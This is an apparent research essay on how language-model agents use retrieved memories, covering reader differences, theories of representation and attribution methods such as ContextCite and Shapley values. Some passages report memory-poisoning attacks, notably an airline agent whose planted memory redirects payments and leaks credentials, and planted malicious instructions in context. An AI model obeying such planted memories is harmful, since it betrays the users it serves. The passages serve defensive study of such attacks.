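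The gap between readers also seems to be larger on harder questions. On the LoCoMo sample, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 Flash both scored between 91 and 94 percent at every level of reasoning that Fu and colleagues tried. On 200 questions from BEAM, which tests skills such as ordering events and noticing contradictions, GPT-6 Luna scored 57.9 and Qwen 70.8 with reasoning turned off. It isn't clear that both models used the same BEAM store, so part of this 13-point gap could come from differences in the memories.

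### What happens inside the reader

A language model can answer from the retrieved text or from what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge), and the two may conflict. For example, a user might ask what to put in a satay sauce for Dana. The model learned in training that satay sauce usually contains peanuts, but a retrieved note in its prompt rules them out.

In a standard Transformer, the words "cannot eat peanuts" can affect the answer only if some attention heads carry information from them to the position where the model predicts the next token. There, that information combines with what the model learned in training to determine the score for each possible token.

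As a simplified picture, imagine that the model is choosing between "sunflower" and "peanut". Let $c$ be the amount by which the note favors "sunflower" and $a$ the amount by which training favors "peanut". If the two contributions simply add up, then

$$P(\text{sunflower}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c - a)}}$$

A reader with $c = 3$ and $a = 2$ chooses sunflower seeds 73 percent of the time, while one with $c = 2$ and $a = 3$ chooses them only 27 percent of the time. The note affects both readers, but only the first is likely to serve Dana something safe. Real models combine the two sources over many layers, and each source can alter the other in any of them, so no one can read $c$ and $a$ directly from a network.

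Yeh and Li looked for traces of this competition in their three models. They compared the final layer's values with and without a document, at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes the first token of its answer. A random document changed these values substantially, and the larger the change, the more often the model abstained. A relevant document changed them much less. In the base models, random documents also caused little change, which fits those models' tendency to answer rather than abstain.

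Yeh and Li infer that relevant documents mostly confirm what a model already knows, which is plausible for questions the model can answer without them. They also found that relevant documents made models more confident in correct answers, but the effect was statistically significant in only seven of twelve combinations of model and question set.

The inference is less convincing for the hard questions. By definition, Gemma got all of these wrong without a document, and the tuned version got 65.2 percent right with a relevant one. The document must therefore have had a large effect on the answers, even though it changed the final values only a little. The values may mainly reflect whether the model is about to answer or decline. If so, replacing one name with another could require a much smaller change than replacing a name with an apology. A simple classifier could still distinguish the values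 for a relevant document from those for no document.

In Llama 4, the values at layer 12 were similar for relevant, distracting and random documents. By layer 23, the random documents had separated from the rest. Relevant and distracting documents began to separate only at about layer 35 and never did so completely, which may be why distracting documents mislead readers so often. An encoder also has difficulty separating the two, since a distracting document is by definition one that closely resembles the question.

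After layer 35, the values for prompts with relevant documents moved toward those for prompts without any. Yeh and Li take this as a sign that the later layers rely more on parametric knowledge than on the retrieved text. But later layers also prepare the next token, so if a model would give the same answer with or without the document, its values should converge near the end regardless of the answer's source. Yeh and Li summarize an earlier probing study by Wadhwa and colleagues (2024) as finding that models relied heavily on the context when it contained a relevant document, which is almost the opposite tendency.

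Yeh and Li observed these values without changing them, so they can't determine which source caused an answer. Activation patching could help determine this. A researcher would run the reader once with "Dana cannot eat peanuts" and once with "Dana cannot eat shellfish", then copy the output of one attention head at a time from the first run into the second. If copying a head's output lowered the score for peanuts in the satay sauce, that head would be carrying information about the allergy to the answer. Repeating the test in a second reader would show whether the readers disagree because the second reader's heads carry less of the note or because its later layers outweigh it.

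In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test with the rigged tool, Claude Opus 4.6 relied on its own calculation rather than the result in its context. This is a single example of a conflict between context and computation, so it doesn't show how often a model would override a stored memory. Liu and colleagues' patching experiments covered more examples, but they tested how a model judges whether a document is relevant, which is a different step from using it to answer.

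### When the choice of reader matters

The reader matters least when the prompt states the needed fact plainly and the reader is capable enough to use it. Yeh and Li's three tuned models handled this case about equally well. SoMem's readers could usually get the fact into the prompt themselves by searching until they found it. Dana's allergy is this kind of memory if the note reaches the prompt.

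The choice of language model matters much more when the search returns nothing useful, when the memory is advice that a weaker model can't apply, or when a note leaves out the conclusion and the model can't check the original. The prompt can widen or narrow any of these differences between models, so a result for one model and prompt may not hold for the same model in another agent with a different prompt.

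An explanation of why the encoder found the right note is likely to be useful whichever capable language model reads the note, because most of them will do the same thing with it. An investigator learns much less about the agent's behavior from an explanation of a failed search, even though failures are often what they most want to understand. After the failed search for Saturday's meal, one model might reply that it lacks the information, another might suggest satay from general knowledge, and a third might search again, find that Dana is coming, and then look up her diet.

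A developer who replaces the language model but keeps the memory store can test whether the same memory affects the two models differently by running both on a saved set of prompts with their retrieved memories and comparing the answers. The set should include prompts for which the search failed, because prompts with the right memory may show no difference between the models.

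## Does a stored memory mean anything apart from its reader?

One version of the objection to studying the encoder is that a memory's effect depends on which language model reads it, and differences between readers support this. A stronger version, again a reconstruction, holds that a memory means nothing until a language model reads it. An explanation of the encoder would then leave out the part of the system that gives the memory its content.

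Philosophers have long argued about what makes a state of an animal or machine mean one thing and not another. Their theories assign the reader different roles. When applied to an agent, they also give different answers for a stored sentence, a vector used for search, and a vector that the language model receives directly.

### Information and function

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses them to illustrate natural information, a lawful connection between two conditions that requires no mind and no purpose. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build meaning out of such connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he held that a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if $C$ holds and, given certain background conditions,

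$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

In a neighborhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing doorbell indicates that a person is at the door. If squirrels start ringing doorbells too, the same sound no longer indicates a person.

Because indication can't be mistaken by this definition, it can't account for misrepresentation, as when someone glimpses crumpled paper and takes it for a cat. In 1986 Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. The state acquires this function through evolution or learning and may later fail to perform it.

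Dretske saw a problem with this proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets have then misrepresented the surroundings if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. The theory doesn't determine which description of their function is right.

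Dretske required that the creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same condition, so that its state could not represent just a fixed list of cues. The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so the list of cues is fixed after all. A frozen encoder is in a similar position, because its training has ended and its only contact with Dana is through words. On Dretske's theory, its embedding of the peanut note might represent a food allergy, or only the presence of words that tend to accompany food allergies.

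### Meaning as use

According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in her 1989 paper "Biosemantics" that how a representation is used, not how it is produced, determines its content. In her account, every representation has a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the beavers that dive for cover are the consumers.

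Millikan works out a signal's content by looking at past occasions when the consumer's response succeeded and asking what had to be true for it to succeed. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. This fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so the signal from the frog's eyes means "food here". The bacteria's magnets likewise signal the direction away from oxygen, because moving that way kept earlier bacteria alive. A signal need not be reliable to have content, so a cautious beaver's splash means danger even if many of its splashes are false alarms.

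Critics say that this method gives some signals the wrong content. An infected fly would not have helped the frog's ancestors, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food here". Millikan replies that the frog's eyes can't detect infection, so indicating it can't be their function. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that enjoy a brain state caused by the color red. They climb a hill each morning to see something red, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. The trait spread only because of that protection, so on Millikan's theory the state means "no predators here", even in a kimu that has never seen a predator and would walk into a group of them to see something red.

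Millikan accepts this result because she thinks what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Karen Neander developed a rival theory, closer to Dretske's, in which the state means "red" because the kimu's eyes evolved to produce it in response to red things.

The two camps overlap more than this suggests. Dretske's later theory depends on function as well as information. Millikan rejects the reading on which the consumer alone fixes content, and in 2017 she argued that a representation produced in the normal way always carries natural information about its content. In her reply to Nicholas Shea, she discusses his proposal to add an explicit requirement that simple representations carry such information.

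### Criteria for neural networks

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas common to many of these theories into tests for language models. She divides a network into an upstream part, which produces internal values $h$, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. The values represent a property $Z$ of the input if they meet three criteria:

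- *Information*: the values carry information about $Z$.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the values could, at least in principle, be wrong about $Z$.

To test for information, a researcher trains a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts $Z$ from $h$. If the probe's average prediction error on new inputs, measured as cross-entropy, is $L$, then the information that $h$ carries about $Z$ satisfies

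$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. Suppose half the notes in a store state a prohibition and half do not, so that $H(Z)$ is one bit. A probe with an error of 0.2 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a note is a prohibition.

A successful probe shows only that someone could extract the information. To test whether the system uses it, Harding would edit $h$ so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about $Z$ while other information stays the same, and then check whether the system does its task worse. Choosing the probes is hard because they need to resemble how the downstream part handles a property such as prohibition, and researchers can write down every operation of that part without knowing how it does this.

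The third criterion matters for explaining failures. In one of Harding's examples, a network wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the network represented "waltzes" as a verb, but this explains the error only if the network can represent a word's part of speech incorrectly.

Not everyone accepts all three criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes, because a test of use can already involve switching a model's internal values for true and false. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops misrepresentation, and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, so a finding about one task may not carry over to another. This objection matters for memory vectors, which a system may use for several tasks.

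### A sentence anyone can read

The stored note "Dana cannot eat peanuts" has a meaning in English that doesn't depend on any particular language model. If an assistant with this note in memory suggests peanut satay anyway, the note still means the same thing. We can call the suggestion a mistake only because it conflicts with that meaning.

A use theory leads to the same conclusion, because the sentence has users other than any one reader. According to *Millikan, meaning and minimalism*, Millikan holds that public languages exist for communicating about the world and that the people who share one need not have the same psychology. The note gets its meaning from a long history of use among English speakers, so two language models with very different internals can both read it correctly, as two people can.

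How a text is used still matters in some cases. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, observes that a list can be an inventory of a bag, which is wrong if it doesn't match the contents, or an instruction for what to put in the bag. Suppose the household assistant's store contains "coconut milk, rice, tofu" with no heading. A reader would know what each word means but not whether the assistant should buy these things or already has them. A writer model can prevent this by adding "Shopping list:" to the memory.

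A writer could also use abbreviations that people don't recognize, or not specify which of two Danas it means. A person inspecting the store can notice either problem and ask for clearer notes. So the stronger version of the objection fails for most text memories, although it has some force when the writer and reader share conventions that nobody else knows.

### A vector for searching

In an ordinary agent, the search uses the embedding, and the reader never receives it. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that Millikan does not seem to require the consumer of a representation to be a cognitive system, so the search's similarity formula could qualify. Training also shaped the encoder to work with this formula by rewarding it for placing related texts close together.

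Millikan's method gives the embedding a different meaning from the note's. The search succeeds when the note's vector lies near the vectors of queries the note would help with, so the embedding means something like "this text suits questions about Dana and food" rather than "Dana can't eat peanuts".

The dispute over the kimu also arises for embeddings. Suppose an encoder learned to respond to shared words because texts with shared words were usually relevant in its training data. In a new memory store, it gives a high score to an irrelevant note that repeats the user's words. On Millikan's theory, the embedding has misrepresented the note as relevant. On a theory like Neander's, the embedding correctly represents which words the note contains, and the mistake was to rely on those words in a store where they don't signal relevance. Either way, to determine what the embedding means, a researcher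 has to know what the encoder learned and from which examples, as well as the similarity formula.

The formula does make Harding's test of use much easier. Suppose an embedding has three entries, for Dana, cooking and prohibition, and consider two notes:

| Stored note | Embedding | Score for "What should I cook for Dana?" | Score for "Is there anything Dana must avoid?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana cannot eat peanuts | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.768 | 0.744 |
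| Dana loves peanuts | (0.48, 0.64, −0.6) | 0.768 | 0.024 |

The embedding of the cooking question is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the embedding of the question about what to avoid is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A probe that uses the sign of the third entry can distinguish the notes perfectly, so their embeddings carry information about the prohibition. But the search doesn't use that information to answer the cooking question. Setting the third entry to zero, without rescaling the vectors, leaves both scores at 0.768. For the question about what to avoid, the same edit gives both notes a score of 0.384, so the search can no longer rank one above the other.

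By Harding's criteria, then, the same embedding represents the prohibition for one set of questions but not for another. This illustrates the objection that her criteria depend on the task. The difference also matters in practice because an investigator who found the prohibition with a probe or by embedding inversion might wrongly assume that it affects every search.

Finding a direction for prohibition in a real embedding takes more work, but once researchers have found one, they can calculate its effect on every score with simple arithmetic and without a language model.

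### Memories that arrive as vectors

Latent memory gives the reader vectors instead of text. In xRAG, which Xin Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, the encoder embeds each stored passage. A small network called a projector then converts each retrieved passage's embedding into a vector the same size as the language model's vector for one token. The language model receives this vector in place of the passage, along with the question. Training adjusts only the projector, while the encoder and language model stay frozen. In part of the training, the language model has to restate the passage from this one vector.

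For a question $q$ and a memory with text $m$ and embedding $e(m)$, the probability that the reader takes action $a$ is then

$$P(a \mid q, m) = P(a \mid q, e(m))$$

In xRAG, the encoder both selects the memory and supplies its content, so the text affects the action only through its embedding. If the encoder gave "Dana cannot eat peanuts" and "Dana can eat peanuts" the same vector, no language model could respond to them differently. With text memory, the same failure might do no harm, because the search would still return the note to the language model with the word "cannot" in it.

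A stored vector's meaning depends partly on its reader. Rotating every embedding in the same way does not change search results, because search depends only on the vectors' positions relative to one another. An xRAG projector and its language model depend on each vector's own position, so a projector trained on the original vectors would receive unfamiliar input after the rotation and could produce nonsense. As Harding puts it, individual messages are informative only relative to a way of decoding them.

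Both the search system and the language model use the same xRAG embedding, so on a use theory it may have two meanings. For the search system, it means that the passage suits certain questions, while for the language model it may mean that Dana can't eat peanuts, if the projector learned in training to pass this on. The encoder's developers trained it only for search, so its training didn't particularly favor preserving details that don't help match texts to queries.

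*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) describes a design that stores much more per word. As a language model reads, it computes a *key* and a *value* for each token at each layer. To write the next token, it compares a new vector with the keys and combines the values whose keys match best. Normally a model can do this only for the text in its context window. Oskin's system saves the keys and values of older text in the computer's main memory and returns some of them to the model when it needs them.

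The system works in four steps:

1. It keeps the most recent 8,192 tokens in place and saves the keys and values of everything before them.
2. It indexes the saved text by its unusual words and records the sentences in which each word last appeared.
3. When a request arrives, it looks up the request's unusual words and loads the keys and values of the matching sentences into a band of 16,384 slots.
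4. Only then does the model process the request. If the answer introduces another unusual word, the system loads that word's sentences and processes the request again.

This design has no separate encoder. A word index selects the memories, and the reader itself computed their vectors, so interpreting the encoding step would mean interpreting a full language model. The argument that encoders are tractable because they are small doesn't apply here.

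Oskin tested the design on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B without changing their weights. In documents of up to a million tokens, the models recovered a planted seven-digit code 99 or 100 times out of 100. This is good evidence that the stored vectors can convey an exact string to the model that made them. On a broader set of long-document tasks, Llama scored 70.8 with the design and 69.9 with ordinary attention, while Mistral scored 67.8 with the design and 75.5 with ordinary attention.

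Other results show how closely the vectors depend on their reader. The model needs its own values, and Oskin found that a wrong value was worse than none. When several similar passages compete, the model uses the one that was present when it processed the key word of the question. A passage loaded later has no effect until the model processes the question again. The stored information is the same in both cases, but the model uses it in only one, which is the difference between Harding's first two criteria.

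An investigator who kept the original document could look up which sentence each set of keys and values came from. But that sentence may not be everything the model received, because a token's values can also carry information from the text before it. If the saved sentence is "She can't eat them", its values might convey that "she" is Dana and "them" is peanuts, because the model read the previous sentence first. They might also convey something from the earlier text that nobody meant to save.

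### What such vectors convey

Some vectors come with a model trained to turn them back into text. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* describes SONAR, a system from Meta that compresses up to 512 tokens of text into 1,024 numbers, which a second network turns back into text. In principle, someone could inspect a memory stored this way by reading the second network's output.

The review's author tried this on a paragraph about SONAR itself. The output was fluent and mostly accurate, but where the original said that one can embed a text in French and decode it in English, the output said that the vectors "can be decoded into French and encoded into English". A similar error in a note about two dinner guests could switch which of them has the allergy. Another system, given a different paragraph, changed the name "T5 Bottleneck" to "TomatoBox".

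The output alone doesn't show which network made the mistake. The encoder may have failed to store which language went with which verb, or the decoding network may have decoded a correct vector wrongly. Decoding also shows only what one network can extract. The agent's own reader might extract less, or use a detail that the decoding network didn't extract. A decoding network can also fill gaps from its own knowledge, as Li and colleagues found with models that describe activations.

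Testing what the reader itself receives avoids some of these problems. Oskin's test does this with planted codes of seven random digits, which a model couldn't guess. But recovering a code doesn't show that the reader would also recover a prohibition, especially in a system like xRAG that reduces a whole passage to one vector. A similar test could store pairs of notes that differ by one word, such as "can" and "cannot", and check whether the reader answers differently.

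### Which objection survives

Stored sentences mean something apart from their reader because their meaning is public, and so do search vectors because a known formula uses them. The claim that a memory means nothing apart from its reader is most plausible for latent memory, but only if use determines meaning. A follower of Dretske would say that a latent vector represents whatever training gave it the function of indicating, whether or not the current language model uses it well.

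The experiments that swapped readers showed that the same memory can lead different readers to different actions. This is true of all three kinds of memory, whether or not a memory means anything apart from its reader.

The practical objection concerns what an investigator can know, and it is much stronger for latent memory. Suppose the assistant suggests satay for Dana. If its memory is text, the investigator can find "Dana cannot eat peanuts" in the prompt and conclude that the language model failed to use the note. If the memory reached the model as a vector, the prohibition may already have been missing from that vector.

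Studying the encoder can help here in a way that it can't with text memory. If a note that permits an action and a note that prohibits it have the same embedding, changing the reader won't fix the fault. If a probe can tell their embeddings apart, the prohibition was available in the embedding, and the investigator has to find out whether the projector passed it on and what the language model did with it. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that this probe can't detect.

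## Can the encoder and the reader be explained together?

If the note "Dana cannot eat peanuts" is in the prompt, the search returned it, but it may not have affected the answer. The simplest test is to delete the note, run the language model again and compare the two answers. Several methods build on this test, and some also apply it to the encoder, so one procedure covers the whole path from request to answer.

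### Removing parts of the input

Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems*, extend an earlier method called RAG-Ex. They use the same four steps for both networks:

1. Split the input into parts. These are the words of a retrieved text for the encoder, and the sentences of the prompt for the language model.
2. Leave out one part at a time.
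3. Run the network on each shortened input.
4. Compare each result with the original. For the encoder, this is the change in cosine similarity to the question, and for the language model, the difference between the two answers.

RAG-Ex doesn't need access to the weights, so it also works on proprietary models. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RAG-Ex was tested with six kinds of change to the text, including synonyms, antonyms and a different word order, and that leaving out one token at a time identified the critical tokens best.

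Sudhi and colleagues asked users to mark the parts they thought mattered, and the explanations of the language model matched these marks with an F1 score of 76.9 percent. This agreement shows that the explanations seem sensible to people, but a model may rely on a sentence that no user would choose.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, check their explanations against the model's own behavior. Let $v$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which sentences stay in the prompt, and let $f(v)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer. ContextCite approximates this probability with a simple sum:

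$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The method removes random sets of sentences, computes $f(v)$ for each set, and fits the weights $w_i$ with a procedure that sets most of them to zero. Each weight is the score of one sentence. Suppose the reader writes "Leave out the peanuts" with probability 0.9 when it has the note and 0.3 when it doesn't. The left side is then about 2.2 with the note and −0.8 without it, so the note's weight is about 3.0.

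In one example, 32 random sets were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs. This works because a few sentences usually account for a statement. Each run is also short, since the model only scores its original answer instead of writing a new one.

On three kinds of task, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives at finding sentences whose removal made the original answer less likely. One alternative used an encoder to measure how closely each sentence resembled the answer, which is evidently not a reliable guide to what caused it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite scored those instructions highest more than 95 percent of the time.

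A citation that the model writes itself serves a different purpose, which is to identify a text that supports the answer. If the assistant suggests satay because it misread a note, removing the note would change the suggestion, even though no text supports it.

Developers can reduce the computation further by running the tests on a smaller model. *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller substitutes gave less faithful results, which fits the evidence that different readers use the same text differently.

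### When memories overlap

Suppose the store also contains "Dana is allergic to peanuts", and the search returns both notes. The reader leaves out peanuts with probability 0.9 if it has at least one of the notes and 0.3 if it has neither. Deleting only one note leaves the probability at 0.9, so a leave-one-out test gives each note a score of zero, even though together they raise the probability by 0.6.

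*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of explanations based on removal. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with three roles in a team of language-model agents. The roles received 3, 11 and 0 points under a fuller calculation, but 0, 8 and 0 when they were left out one at a time. Memory stores probably have the same problem, because users repeat themselves and not every system merges repeated facts.

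The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, avoids it. If $v(S)$ is the result with the set of memories $S$, and there are $n$ memories in total, the value of memory $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the amount that the memory adds when the memories enter the prompt one by one, averaged over every possible order. Each peanut note comes before the other in half the orders, where it adds 0.6. It adds nothing in the other half, so its average is 0.3.

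ContextCite's random sets sometimes omit both notes, so it can detect their effect too. But it underrates a fact that appears many times. If $m$ notes are interchangeable and have a total effect $c$ on the left side of its formula, a short calculation gives each a weight of about $c/2^{m-1}$, ignoring the fitting procedure's preference for zeros. With two copies, each gets half of the effect, but with five, each gets only a sixteenth, whereas the Shapley value would give each a fifth.

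Memories can also depend on one another. To answer "What should I make on Saturday?" safely, the assistant may need both the note about Dana's visit and the note about her allergy. Deleting either one removes the whole benefit, so a leave-one-out test gives each note full credit. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, but you can't tell from the two scores alone that neither note helps without the other.

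An exact Shapley value requires a run for every subset of the memories, so five memories need 32 runs, ten need 1,024 and 20 need over a million.

### Replaying an agent's actions

When an agent takes many steps, a memory that changes one tool call can alter everything after it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the agent's state just before an action and continues from there twice, once with the original memories and once with one memory altered. Both continuations start with the same tools, environment and random seed. *DriftGuard* repeats each comparison and takes a majority vote on what changed.

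They use a language model to rewrite the memory instead of deleting it. The rewrite removes a suspected harmful instruction and keeps the harmless facts. This is a useful precaution because deleting a memory also shortens the prompt, which could itself change the agent's behavior. Zhao and colleagues found an agent that did about as well with irrelevant text as with real lessons.

In their example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. One is harmless but has high scores for relevance and attention. Another looks routine but directs payments to an attacker. Only rewriting the payment memory stops the agent from leaking the user's credentials, so an investigator who relied on the relevance score would have blamed the harmless one.

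Testing five memories takes five extra replays for every action, which is too slow for a live service. Pan and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the results of such replays from information available before the agent acts. An investigator who wants to measure a memory's effect, rather than predict it, still has to run the replay.

*ConMem* (2026) makes a similar comparison before a system decides whether to keep a memory. It generates answers with and without the memory for three invented requests: one where the memory should help, one where it is irrelevant, and one where it could mislead because circumstances have changed. For the peanut note, the third request might be about dinner for a different guest.

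Removing memories from the prompt can't explain a failed search, because the missing memory was never there. The investigator has to add it and run the reader again. If the answer improves, the problem was in the search or the stored text. If it doesn't, a better search wouldn't have helped.

### Comparing the ranking with the reader's use

In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) explain both networks and then compare the results. For the encoder, they divide each similarity score among the words of the text. For the reader, they estimate each document's Shapley value from at most ten runs per document. They can then check whether the documents the encoder ranked highest also had the most influence on the answer.

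They paired two encoders, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, with three readers. They call it *wasted retrieval* when the encoder's top document is not among those that most influence the reader. The table shows how often this happened with ten documents in the prompt and a cutoff of three. Each percentage is an average calculated from the published results for the six pairs.

| Questions | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
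|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 63.3 | 64.2 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 41.0 |
| TREC CAsT (conversational search) | 39.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 46.0 |
| QAMPARI (several answers each) | 26.7 | 29.0 | 25.5 | 18.5 | 39.5 |

Changing the encoder moved the average by at most 2.3 points, while changing the reader moved it by 12.5 to 36 points. With 100 or 200 questions per set, the encoder difference could easily be chance. Gemma had the lowest rate on PopQA and the highest on the other two sets, so no reader followed the ranking most closely on all three.

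If the reader's use of the documents were unrelated to the ranking, the rate would be 60 or 70 percent, depending on how one counts the ranks. Llama and Qwen exceeded both figures on PopQA, so the ranking did not predict which documents they used there. This may be because passages from the same Wikipedia page repeat one another.

Wasted retrieval isn't always a mistake, because a good reader should ignore a useless document even if the encoder ranked it first. On PopQA and QAMPARI, though, answers tended to be correct when the encoder and the reader agreed more closely.

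### Lessons linked to their evidence

Removing a memory can show whether it changed an action, but not whether it was true. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiTrace, a system that lets agents check their memories against records of past tasks. For each task, it keeps the full record, a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and up to three short lessons, all linked together. The agent starts a new task with every lesson in its prompt and can open the records behind them. The researchers instruct it to do so when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt.

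The researchers tested WikiTrace with DeepSeek V4 Flash on eight sets of tasks, including simulated households, science experiments and customer service. A comparison agent had the same lessons but no access to the records. *Regression* is the percentage of failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory.

| Memory | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7 (on rerunning) |
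| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5 |
| Lessons with linked records | 90.2 | 4.5 |

When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it usually solved. Researchers who ran each task only once could have wrongly attributed these failures to the agent's memory. WikiTrace cost 17 percent more per task than the lessons alone. Some of its benefit may come from the instruction to check lessons, because the agent also did better than the comparison agent in runs where it opened no records.

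GPT-5.6 Sol read the agent's reasoning in three of the test environments and labelled why the agent opened each record and what it was looking for. Three language models decided by majority vote what effect the record had. In 43 percent of the runs that opened a record, the contents changed the agent's plan by revising a lesson (24 percent), adding a missing detail (14 percent) or supplying a new fact (4 percent). These runs scored 8.3 points above the comparison agent, while runs in which the record only confirmed the plan or went unused scored 4.4 points above it. The agent chose when to open a record, so the runs may also have differed in other ways.

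Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 355 failures from five memory systems, including WikiTrace, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| A sound lesson didn't apply to the task | 41 |
| The agent misread or misused a sound lesson | 45 |
| The agent ignored a better lesson | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

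According to one wrong lesson about a simulated household, the task of examining an object under a lamp was complete once the object lay beside the lit lamp. In an original record, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp from the fourth turn, but the task ended only when the agent picked it up on the eighth. An analysis of an encoder might show why such a lesson matched a new task, but not that the lesson was false, that the agent checked it, or that the check changed the agent's plan. However, WikiTrace's results don't measure the encoder's importance, because every lesson is already in the prompt.

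The labels are only fairly reliable. Agreement between two models, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on why the agent opened a record and 0.63 on what it was looking for. In Gao, Sun and colleagues' *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), two people sorting descriptions of agent behavior reached 0.87 for broad categories and 0.72 for narrower ones. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels describe the agent's stated reasoning, which may not be what produced the outcome.

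There is some evidence that written reasoning affects actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave agents pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked. With their own reasoning, the agents never moved the locked file. When the experimenters inserted reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. The inserted reasoning clearly influenced the action, but the experiment doesn't show that written reasoning includes everything that influences an action.

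### Steering the search and measuring the answer

Researchers who steer a search through an encoder's features could also measure how the reader responds. No published study seems to have done this. Kang and colleagues measured the effect on search results. Shin and Kim did the same and left the use of steering in RAG systems to future work.

For the household assistant, a researcher could strengthen the food-allergy feature in the vector for "What should I make on Saturday?", record the new list of retrieved memories, and run the reader several times on the old and new lists. Comparing the results with those from an equally large change in a random direction would show whether the feature mattered. The researcher would also need to search with the SAE's reconstruction of the vector, leaving all features unchanged, because reconstruction alone can alter the results.

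When the reader receives only text, changing the query's vector can affect the answer only by changing the list of retrieved texts. If the list stays the same, any difference between answers must be due to chance.

### An experiment to measure each part's share

A better test of the dispute would pair each of several encoders with each of several readers and run every pair on the same requests. The store has to stay frozen, or the pairs would soon have different memories. The researcher also has to log the exact text that reaches the reader, because readers that share a store may still read different passages, as in the SoMem experiment.

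If $y$ is the score for encoder $e$, reader $r$ and request $q$ on run $t$, a simple model is

$$y_{erqt} = \mu + \alpha_e + \beta_r + \gamma_{er} + \delta_q + \varepsilon_{erqt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_e$ the effect of the encoder, $\beta_r$ the effect of the reader and $\delta_q$ the difficulty of the request. The *interaction*, $\gamma_{er}$, is whatever is particular to one pairing, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation, including chance. Suppose two encoders and two readers give these percentages of safe answers:

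| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Encoder B | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Mean | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The encoder effects are ±15 points and the reader effects ±10. Adding them to the overall mean predicts 70 + 15 + 10 = 95 percent for Encoder A with Reader 1, but the actual figure is 90, so the interaction is −5 points. Its size is 5 points for every pair. Summed over the four pairs, the squared effects are 900 for the encoder, 400 for the reader and 100 for the interaction, or 64, 29 and 7 percent of the total. The interaction arises because the readers differ by only 10 points with the better encoder but by 30 with the worse one. Yeh and Li found a similar pattern with relevant and irrelevant documents.

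Repeated runs are necessary to tell a small interaction from chance. With 500 requests and a success rate of 70 percent, the standard error for one encoder-reader pair is about two points. Running each request five times would reduce the error from the reader's randomness, but not the error from the choice of requests. Testing four encoders with four readers on 500 requests, five times each, would take 40,000 agent runs. Randl and colleagues' six pairs come closest to this design, but their table shows which documents the readers used, not how well they answered.

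If the encoder effect were large and the reader effect and interaction were small, the results would support the argument for studying the encoder, because a researcher could predict most differences in behavior from the retrieved text. Large differences between readers given identical text would support the objection, as would a large interaction, because the encoder's effect would then depend on which reader it was paired with.

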